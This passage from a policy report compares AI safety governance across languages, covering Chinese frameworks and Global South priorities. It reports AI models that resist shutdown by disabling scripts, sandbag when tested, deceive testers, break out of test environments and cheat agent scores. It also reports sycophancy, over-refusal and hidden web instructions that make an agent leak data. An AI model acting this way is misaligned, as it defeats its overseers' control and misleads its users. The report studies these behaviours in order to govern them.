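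The team then had each model generate 720 sentences and checked how often the English equivalent of a word appeared inside the model before the word itself. In Mandarin, this happened for 71 percent of the words from Google's Gemma 2 and 41 percent of those from Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. More varied training therefore seems to reduce the reliance on English, although Schut and colleagues note that model size could also contribute. They could also steer a model towards a topic by adjusting its internal numbers, and adjustments derived from English sentences worked better than ones derived from the language the model was writing in.

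None of this proves that a model literally translates into English and back. Numbers that resemble an English word may stand for a concept that English labels most clearly. But if a model's internal numbers for *anquan* are regularly close to those for "security", it may classify Chinese safety rules as security rules even when it reads the original. A team using a model to code Chinese policy could check for this by giving it passages in which the context makes clear whether *anquan* means safety or security.

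### Safeguards in other languages

Language models' built-in safeguards fail more often outside English, especially in languages with little digital text, partly because most safety training is in English. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) worked with 12 European languages and found that training a model only on English examples doesn't reliably protect it in the others, even against the same kinds of harm. Training on several languages can improve a model's safety without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge.

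A cautious model can become less helpful with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured this loss in four open models. In most cases, users of Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai lost more helpfulness than users of English, and many also got weaker protection. Qwen3 seemed to avoid the loss in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to activate.

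A regulator who counts only refusals would miss much of this loss, because models that agreed to answer often gave less detailed and less practical information than they would have without safety training.

Shah and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. They gave six fairly small models statements of opinion, each with two prewritten replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. They checked which reply each model gave a higher probability. The test covered 38 languages and 33 topics, with more than 1.1 million cases in total.

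All six models favoured agreement more often in Khmer, Lao, Burmese and two other languages that are almost absent from standard training than in well-resourced languages. The difference ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36 for Sarvam-M. The difference was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on topics such as illegal activities and drug use.

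A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeable reply about half the time, so some of the increase could be confusion. Confusion can't easily explain why several models picked the agreeable reply more than 70 percent of the time on dangerous topics, unless those replies also used simpler or more common phrases. Two fluent speakers per language checked the translations and agreed with each other in 90 percent of cases, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

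The study also links sycophancy to fertility, the number of tokens per word, but that evidence is weaker. The study counts words by splitting the text at spaces, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words. The measure will therefore treat whole phrases as single words and exaggerate how badly these languages fragment. These languages also have the least training data, so it is hard to separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of scarce data.

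The more hopeful result is that targeted work helps. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the middle group of languages, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in the well-resourced ones. It became much more sycophantic only in the languages its developers hadn't prepared it for. The worst gaps therefore depend partly on which languages developers choose to work on.

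### Local harms need local tests

A language can have plenty of text and still lack tests for the harms its speakers face. Mandarin is one of the best-resourced languages, but Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* that a general safety filter often misses harmful messages from Taiwan. They wrote 400 test messages in Taiwanese Mandarin, half harmful and half similar but harmless. In one pair, one message spreads a rumour that eating shrimp with lemon is poisonous and the other debunks it. Other harmful messages imitate delivery notices from a popular shopping site or offer stock tips from a so-called investment teacher.

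The team used F1 scores to compare its own filter, Breeze Guard, with IBM's general filter, Granite Guardian. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a filter for catching harmful messages without raising false alarms. Breeze Guard scored 0.17 higher overall and 0.66 higher on scams. The comparison favours Breeze Guard, since the same team built the test and trained the filter on the same six kinds of harm. Even so, the 0.66 gap means that Granite Guardian scored at most 0.34 on scams that many people in Taiwan would recognise at once.

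The Taiwanese test also covers political manipulation, including insults that one party's supporters use for another party. The mainland's standard for generative AI starts its list of risks with incitement to subvert state power. Both concern AI safety in Mandarin, so a comparison that sorted tests by language would group them despite their very different ideas of political harm.

Most safety researchers don't work on languages other than English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Röttger and colleagues, who found that 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78 percent, were only in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues, covered nearly 300 publications. Hsu and colleagues summarise it as showing that the gap between English and other languages is growing, and that even well-resourced languages other than English get very little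 attention.

Yong and colleagues also found that safety papers are often poor at documenting which languages they studied. If a paper reports that a model is safe without naming a language, readers will probably assume the result applies to every language, when it most likely applies only to English. Governance comparisons have the same flaw and mislead readers in a similar way.

Translating English tests is the cheapest way to fill the gap, but it carries over English ideas about what to test. For example, Hsu and colleagues' shrimp rumour wouldn't appear in a translated American test. *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (Olofsson, 2026) describes an African alternative, UbuntuGuard, for which 155 experts from six countries wrote the questions. According to Olofsson, UbuntuGuard shows that tests designed around English overstate models' safety in other languages.

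Olofsson, a UN official writing in a personal capacity, also argues that no major jurisdiction would stop a company from deploying a high-risk system that works well in one language and badly in another, citing examples that include the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. This is a sweeping claim for an opinion piece, and a regulator could perhaps interpret a general duty of accuracy as covering every language in which a company offers its product. But companies have little reason to pay for tests in small languages if the duty covers them only under a generous interpretation, which is partly why civil society groups ask for explicit requirements.

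### Harms that leave no record

Gaps in testing also affect governance comparisons, because officials find it hard to write rules about a harm that nobody has measured. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 2 percent of English conversations and 6 percent of Albanian ones. If testers ask it 1,000 questions in English and none in Albanian, they record 20 failures, all in English, and Albanian appears to have no problem even though its failure rate is three times as high. If they then ask 100 questions in Albanian, they should find about six failures, which still looks better than 20 unless they report rates.

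An Albanian ministry that looks for evidence of language models giving unsafe medical advice in Albanian will find nothing to cite, and may leave the subject out of its AI strategy. A research team that later codes the strategy will correctly record the omission. Better translation or a more accurate coding model wouldn't change the result, because the priority isn't in the text.

*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) provides a safety test in Albanian, with 2,951 prompts on subjects that include self-harm, violence and bad health advice. Earlier multilingual tests either left Albanian out or used machine translations of English prompts. For this test, an Albanian writer imitated the short questions that people type. The prompts are in the standard written language, so they may miss slang and dialect, which people often use for the subjects a safety test needs to cover.

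Zaghouani and colleagues offer the prompts to other researchers on request and report no results for any model. A table of known AI failures by language would therefore still have no data for Albanian, and whoever compiles it should leave that cell blank rather than enter zero.

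## What Chinese-language sources say about AI safety

Chinese has plenty of published material on AI safety. Party leaders, regulators, standards bodies, think tanks, companies and scientists all write about it, and an English article can present any of them as "China". In September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at the American company Anthropic. Two weeks later, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, said that warnings about such dangers seem remote and Western to many Chinese people. It described a belief that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. Both articles can be accurate, since officials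 who believe they could stop a rogue AI may still want to practise doing so.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

Party leaders' speeches carry the most weight but contain little detail. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven top leaders, compared AI to a car on a highway that nobody should speed up without working brakes (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*). In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delay regulation. The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that he mentioned labour disruption, security threats and ethical lapses.

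The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has direct power over companies, which must file a model with it before they can legally launch a chatbot. TC260, the standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance. One of the CAC's technical centres helped draft the latest version of TC260's safety framework, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on 新华网, the state news agency's website. So although the framework is voluntary, it is probably a good guide to the regulator's thinking. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests models and helps set standards, but its reports are not binding.

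Scholars have less power than officials and can propose stronger measures. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises. They proposed international emergency rules for suspending risky experiments and halting the release of models. But as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the legal power to pause high-risk AI, with strict criteria to prevent abuse. He concedes that Chinese lawyers don't agree that the country needs a general AI law.

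By July 2025 China had a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. There, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The association's name pairs safety with development, as most Chinese policy texts do.

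### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, so readers can follow how official concerns have changed. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products.

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework listed the danger of AI seizing control last among its ethical risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called its treatment of frontier risks substantial. Version 1.0 also covered access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Its only mention of jobs was a vague phrase about AI transforming traditional views on employment,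 fertility and education.

Version 2.0 adds a category of "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. SESEC lists job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education among them. The passage on work now states bluntly that AI makes labour less valuable and will significantly reduce demand for traditional labour.

The drafters also wrote more about catastrophes. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the Carnegie analysis of version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point to a passage on terrorists who might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The drafters recommend keeping sensitive material in these fields out of training data. Version 2.0 also has the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open models, which criminals can download and retrain. A new appendix on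 trustworthy AI begins with human control, and the framework recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The English text uses "loss of control" both for AI escaping human control and for weapons knowledge reaching people who might misuse it, so a search for the phrase would mix the two dangers.

Version 2.0 has five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on what people use a system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore be low-risk when it recommends films and several levels higher when it helps run a power grid.

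By September 2026, version 3.0 could draw on actual incidents. It lists model risks including taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems.

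These behaviours now come fourth in the framework's first list of risks, after false answers, unreliable safeguards and attacks through malicious input. The more extreme possibility of AI escaping human control altogether still comes at the end of a sentence about derivative risks. But TC260 treats it as more than a remote idea in the preface, writing that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that people need to watch whether they can still foresee and control where it goes.

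| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last item under ethical risks | Human control heads a new appendix; circuit breakers for extreme situations | Refusing shutdown and deceiving testers among model risks; concern about self-improving AI |
| Misuse | Access to weapons knowledge | More detail on weapons; criminals retraining open models | More on automated cyberattacks |
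| Social harms | A vague phrase on employment, fertility and education | New category that covers jobs, energy and education | Category kept; emotional dependence on robots among the risks of physical AI |

English summaries differ even on this short history. Wen and SESEC date the category of derivative risks to version 2.0, but Geopolitechs lists it under version 1.0. The text of version 1.0 has only two main categories, so Wen and SESEC are right.

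### The standard that chatbots have to meet

The generative AI standard requires companies to filter training data and to test a model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The questions must cover every type of content the model generates, in every language the service supports, and companies must update them at least once a month.

The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. Regulators in any country would recognize some of the other risks.

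Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, used a set of sample questions to find out what a violation might look like. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write the questions, which were marketed as a supplement to it. They test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. Under them, academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism. The samples aren't part of the standard, so companies may draw the line elsewhere, but at least some of their writers knew what the standard's drafters wanted.

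When the final national standards appeared in 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* described them as focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. The drafters had removed AI deception and biological weapons from a mandatory standard, while TC260 was writing more about such risks in a voluntary framework.

### Do the same words mean the same risks?

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They published the text in Chinese and English and proposed a system for testing models to guarantee "AI safety and security". Singer read the commitments as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Sheehan has argued that Chinese policy documents now use "AI safety" to include international concerns, especially about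 threats to human existence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

Colville quotes all three and disagrees with them. Ten of the seventeen signatories also contributed to the generative AI standard, which was already being developed when they signed. He infers that the companies used "safety and security" in roughly the same sense as the standard, with political security first.

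That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. TC260 would probably consult China's largest AI companies about any AI standard, and a company can mean different things by safety when it files a chatbot with regulators and when it discusses biological weapons with foreign researchers. By Colville's own account, two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. People who work on both subjects may use the same word, *anquan*, for both.

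Colville's stronger evidence comes from asking three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models praised the government's work on traditional culture and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. A few questions can't establish how often this happens, but the answers show political control reaching users who write in English.

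Sheehan and Singer would probably accept most of this. They write that control over political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far and is unlikely to lose priority. The disagreement is therefore about whether the newer concern with catastrophes will also lead to binding rules.

Their best argument is that TC260 quickly turns its frameworks into standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by autumn 2025 some of those standards, for labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. But a government can want labels on AI-generated content purely to control information. The record is good evidence that the frameworks lead to rules, but not yet good evidence that the frameworks' warnings about loss of control lead to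 rules.

CAICT ranked those warnings fairly low. In a 58-page report from November 2025, it set priorities by the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks by chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It rated loss of control over a self-aware AI as medium to low because it considered this extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

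A different way of calculating risk could easily reverse the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak would do 100 units of harm and has a 90 percent chance of happening, while loss of control would do a million units of harm and has a 0.1 percent chance. Multiplying harm by probability gives 90 for the leak and 1,000 for loss of control. Two people can therefore agree on what loss of control is, how bad it would be and how likely it is, and still rank it differently, a disagreement that translation would not settle.

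CAICT's report supports Colville on another point, observing that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own work goes beyond compliance. When it tested 15 Chinese coding models, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The report left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

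Chinese AI companies publish very little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine models had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). At least five of the nine developers, or their subsidiaries, had signed the 2024 commitments.

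This doesn't mean the companies broke their promise, because the count starts almost four years before the commitments, and companies may test models, as the generative AI standard requires, without publishing the results. A fairer check would cover only releases since December 2024 and leave out minor variants of the same model. Still, outsiders can't confirm a consensus on safeguards when 813 of 857 releases came with no safety disclosure.

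### Xi's speech and what followed

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for better measures against "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Chinese policy had long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), but that word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, meanings that are harder to read into "loss of control".

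Specialists still disagree about what he meant. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a modest but real shift, because leaders used to mention safety at the end of a speech, if at all. She thinks China's leaders can no longer treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem now that Chinese developers are close to the frontier.

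English readers could get quite different ideas of Xi's speech depending on which account they read. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) opens with his call for global cooperation and his objection to "overstretching" national security, a complaint about American restrictions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that opposes building superintelligent AI, opens with his warning about loss of control. Both describe the speech accurately, but readers would need the whole speech to judge how much weight Xi gave each point.

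Concordia AI released its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report three days before Xi spoke, so its later briefs are a better guide to the current position. Its 10 September brief reports that the CAC has flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Among companies, Zhipu (now called Z.AI) released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, the developer of Kimi restricted help with cyberattacks, and DeepSeek has worked on stopping AI agents from cheating to get a better score.

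Research may also be growing, from a small base. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two months can't establish a trend, since one conference deadline could account for much of the difference. More papers also don't guarantee safer models. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, but that protection against loss of control had stagnated.

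The government's other statements differ in emphasis. Four days before Xi's speech, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led set of tests for more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and false answers. In September, the same month TC260 warned about self-improving AI, the foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow development as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). The two positions don't have to conflict, because an official can worry about losing control of AI and still suspect that a slowdown would mainly protect America's lead.

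A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the leadership had raised AI safety for discussion without having decided what to think of it. Since then Xi, the CAC and TC260 have all spoken plainly about loss of control, which supports Sheehan and Singer's view that Chinese officials now share some of the international concern. It also makes CAICT's low ranking from 2025 seem out of date as a summary of the official position. Colville's view is more accurate for the binding rules, where political content still comes first. Officials have also acknowledged that testing is weak. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre admits that China urgently needs regular professional tests of contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of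 safeguards.

The next test will be the rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. TC260 has proposed eight new standards for them and wants to prioritise six within one to two years. Its report on agents mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The passages on deception and biological weapons were dropped from the generative AI standard, but if the final agent standards keep these recommendations, Sheehan and Singer will have a much stronger case.

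### What a comparison of frontier risks would miss

Researchers who compared only the coverage of loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks would find version 3.0 fairly similar to Western documents. They would miss much of what Chinese regulators spend their time on, starting with the control of political content. Even if they left this out on purpose because they don't regard it as safety, they couldn't explain why companies filter training data or keep thousands of test questions, and they might mistake a system built largely to control information for one built to prevent accidents.

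Frontier-risk comparisons would also miss rules that many parents elsewhere would support. In 2026 China banned AI partners for minors. Version 3.0 lists emotional dependence and manipulation as risks of robots that provide companionship or care. These comparisons have no category for the harm to a teenager who falls in love with a chatbot, even though an AI system causes it and the government has acted on it.

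Chinese officials have given more attention to AI's effect on employment, though they do not class it as a frontier risk. A vague phrase in version 1.0 became a direct warning in version 2.0, Li Qiang raised labour disruption in June 2026, and the State Council issued guidance on AI and employment in October. A researcher who codes only for catastrophes would record none of this, although it may be the government concern about AI that matters most to a Chinese office worker.

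Development is harder to classify because version 3.0 of TC260's framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) but, in the same sentence, makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. Someone coding the document could cite that sentence for either side. The framework still lists the loss of foreign chips and software among the inherent risks of AI, and accuses unnamed countries of maliciously cutting off supplies. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that in spring 2026, Chinese experts and industry figures were mainly discussing chip restrictions, model filing, content rules, humanlike AI services and copyright in training data. It also reports that some asked why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it has no basic federal rules.

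Public warnings can be more practical still. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册) in March 2026. "Lobster" here means OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, which the ministry warned could spread misinformation. The national computer emergency team had already warned that instructions hidden on web pages could make the agent leak data. The manual's title passed a million views on the social network RedNote. Researchers searching for "frontier AI" would be unlikely to find the manual, and a machine translation of its title might lead them to think it was about aquaculture.

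### What censorship keeps out

Censorship limits what people in China can publish about AI, so Chinese-language sources don't show everything they think. It restricts some subjects more than others. Zhou can write in an academic journal that China's AI rules are fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly enforced, and Wang can admit on a state broadcaster's website that there are gaps in testing. So if few Chinese authors discuss a technical problem such as deceptive models, a lack of interest is a plausible explanation.

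Silence about political control is much harder to interpret. Colville regards AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information as a catastrophic risk in its own right. A Chinese researcher who agreed with him could hardly publish the argument in China, since even advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to the state in the sample questions. If a search of Chinese journals found no such article, it could be because nobody in China holds this view or because many people do but keep it to themselves.

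The generative AI standard requires companies to filter their training data, so a researcher who asks a Chinese chatbot to summarise local opinion on AI and censorship may get an answer that reflects that filtering. Asking in English doesn't reliably avoid this, as Colville found when he asked about Uyghur culture.

Comparing drafts helps with part of the problem, since an early draft can mention risks that the final text leaves out, as happened with the generative AI standard. Drafts are less useful for finding views that nobody dared to write down. To learn about those, researchers have to talk to people, and the Carnegie programme behind Sheehan and Singer's work uses fieldwork alongside Chinese documents. But it is difficult for others to check what people say in private, and a comparison built only from published documents cannot include it.

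## What governments and researchers in the Global South put first

Much of what governments in the Global South want from AI policy is available in English. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Barbados all publish in English, as do the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Comparisons still leave out many of their priorities or list them under other headings, so language can't be the whole explanation.

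### Ten themes from four forums

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) of the University of Cambridge aimed to correct the usual focus on Washington, Beijing and Brussels. They collected 327 documents on AI that four international forums issued between 2015 and 2024. The African Union issued 99, ASEAN 85, APEC (a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific) 72, and the G20 group of major economies 71. The documents include ministerial declarations, technical guidelines and press releases.

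A language model did the first round of coding. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the final themes by hand and mapped the connections between them. Checking the quotations catches passages the model misread, but not those it skipped.

They conclude that all four forums give priority to the same ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, AI strategy, policy development, international cooperation, education and skills, work, gender equality, and climate and the environment. Safety isn't one of the 40 themes in the study's full chart. The closest are "AI Risks" and "Cybersecurity and Security". The African Union's documents mention digital transformation 66 times and AI risks 19 times. For APEC and ASEAN, AI risks isn't among the top fifteen themes.

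A low count doesn't prove indifference. ASEAN's guide to AI governance, for example, warns that a system can keep learning after release and its decisions may change as a result, a problem safety researchers anywhere would recognise.

The agreement on ten themes is also weaker than it sounds. In the study's charts, international cooperation is missing from APEC's fifteen most emphasised themes, and work is missing from those of ASEAN and the G20. Several of the ten are so broad that almost any document on AI policy would touch on them. The team had earlier studied the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO, and it would be useful to know whether "policy development" ranks as high there.

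Turobov and colleagues argue that the forums use different tools for the same ends, a pattern they call "functional equivalence". To stop AI from treating groups unfairly, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a system under a regulator's supervision. ASEAN asks companies to put safeguards in place. The African Union wants to close the underlying gaps between men and women and between town and country, and the G20 wants training data from many languages and cultures. The argument is a useful warning, because a researcher who looked only for laws like the EU's could miss all four approaches.

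The argument is less convincing as a claim about results. The researchers write that "the safety outcome is the same", but their evidence is policy documents, which show what the forums intend. A declaration can't show whether lenders in Lima and Jakarta now reject equally few qualified borrowers because of bias.

The term also changes meaning. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely, while the African Union wants states to control it. Turobov and colleagues concede that no single policy could combine the two approaches, yet they still call them equivalent because each suits its members' circumstances, a standard that almost any two policies would meet.

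### Whose documents these are

APEC and the G20, two of the study's four forums, are odd choices for a study of the "underrepresented" majority. APEC includes the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, and the G20 also includes Britain, Germany, France and the EU. The two forums supplied 143 of the 327 documents, or 44 percent. The study's summary says the "global majority" accounts for 62 percent of the world's GDP, but that is APEC's share, and the United States and China produce most of it.

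Turobov and colleagues included the G20 because its presidency rotates. They write that non-Western or Global South countries held it in seven of the nine years from 2016 to 2024. The correct number is six, because they count South Africa, which held the presidency for 2025. The G20 AI principles they quote date from Japan's presidency and draw on the OECD's principles. Some of the wording they attribute to ASEAN comes from a joint statement by ASEAN and the United States.

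The corpus appears to be in English, as are all the quotations. This probably omits little from the forums, because ASEAN and APEC work in English and the African Union issues its main texts in it. The bigger loss is at the national level, because the study covers only forum documents. It would exclude an Indonesian ministry's guidance in Indonesian or a Senegalese ministry's in French even if they were translated. Forums also tend to publish what their members can agree on, so a priority that one member rejects can be missing from the texts the study codes. The Caribbean has no forum of its own in the study.

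The study highlights one problem that Western documents seldom address. An ASEAN guideline from 2020 reports that very small businesses employ about 117 million people, far more than formal companies do. A rule that works through employers' legal departments won't reach a street vendor whose payment app scores her for credit. Turobov and colleagues conclude that where there is no employer, governments have to regulate the tool. A coder would probably file the guideline under small business, even though the vendor could lose her livelihood because of a faulty score.

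### Four types, none of them built around safety

Turobov and colleagues see a "third path" between the great powers. Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at the Fudan University centre in Shanghai that publishes the serial on AI governance, doubt that there is only one such path. In *The Differentiated Global South*, they sort countries by capacity and aims. They measure capacity through infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and judge aims from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation.

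| Type | Examples | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development goals |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Control over its own technology and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Working through regional and global bodies |

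Cai and Guan think the Global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" in the near term because its members differ too much in capability, dependence and regulatory preferences. They expect looser cooperation on specific issues, such as the price of computing power, open models and data in local languages. They also warn against "Southern romanticism", by which they mean defending developing countries' right to speak while ignoring their conflicts of interest.

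This is a better description than a single third path, but safety appears in it only as a set of rules that a country adopts from outside. A government with its own safety demands has no obvious place in the scheme. The types are also broad, since ASEAN includes both Singapore, which has a government AI safety institute, and Laos.

Cai and Guan treat capability as the main explanation because it limits which choices a country can make. The differences are large. Cai and Guan put the number of data centres in Africa at about 260, less than 6 percent of the American total. But capability doesn't determine what a government says. Under their scheme, Barbados would be expected to mostly borrow templates from international organisations, yet it co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety four months after their report came out.

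### What leaders asked for in September 2026

AI came up in most speeches when world leaders met at the UN in September 2026. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations, up from five four years earlier, according to a Reuters story published by Dunya News as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Neither count measures how much each leader said about AI.

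*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments. Three of them, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, are OECD members that most people wouldn't place in the Global South. The table covers the other eight and adds the heading a coder might well file each position under.

| Government | Position | Likely heading |
|---|---|---|
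| Argentina | No regulation before harm occurs; limited liability for companies using AI agents | Innovation |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Development |
| Barbados | Every state should help shape the rules | International cooperation |
| DR Congo | A fund for building capacity; a link between AI infrastructure and critical minerals | Development |
| India | Each nation's right to its own models and strategy | Sovereignty |
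| Nigeria | AI for health, education and farming; no surrender to "paranoia" | Innovation |
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI deserves serious thought, but must not restrict access | Safety or development |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules; more processing of minerals in Africa | Development |

Only Pakistan's position would have much chance of being classified under safety. Excluding most of the others from that category would be fair. When South Africa's foreign minister connects AI to the continent's minerals, he is talking about who profits from the technology, and calling this a safety concern would make the term too broad.

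Pakistan's position is harder to classify. Its deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to "pace" frontier AI seriously but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Jahangir and Hendrix list the remark among speeches from the General Assembly's main debate, but their link leads to his Security Council statement. Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026) confirms that he was addressing a Council briefing on AI and international security. A researcher who searched only the General Assembly speeches would miss the remark, even though it is in English.

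Whether pacing becomes gatekeeping depends on how it works. If the leading companies agree to wait six months before training anything more capable than their current models, Pakistan loses little, because it has no company at that level, and its engineers get time to catch up. If the same companies keep developing models but are allowed to sell the strongest ones only to approved countries, Pakistan could fall further behind with each new model. Dar's warning makes sense as an objection to the second policy but not the first. In a dataset with a yes-or-no column for "supports slowing frontier AI", neither answer would record that distinction.

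Nigeria took nearly the opposite view. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading the president's statement, told the assembly that "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but also pointed to its uses in health, education and agriculture. Yet Nigeria's lawmakers are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found, so a comparison based on bills would make the country look stricter than one based on speeches.

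Civil society groups had asked the UN in July for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). The eight governments don't share one. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to any government control over innovation, while DR Congo wants a larger public role in spreading the benefits. The governments come closest to a common demand in saying that developing countries should help write any rules that affect them, but even this fits poorly with Milei's view that governments shouldn't regulate in advance.

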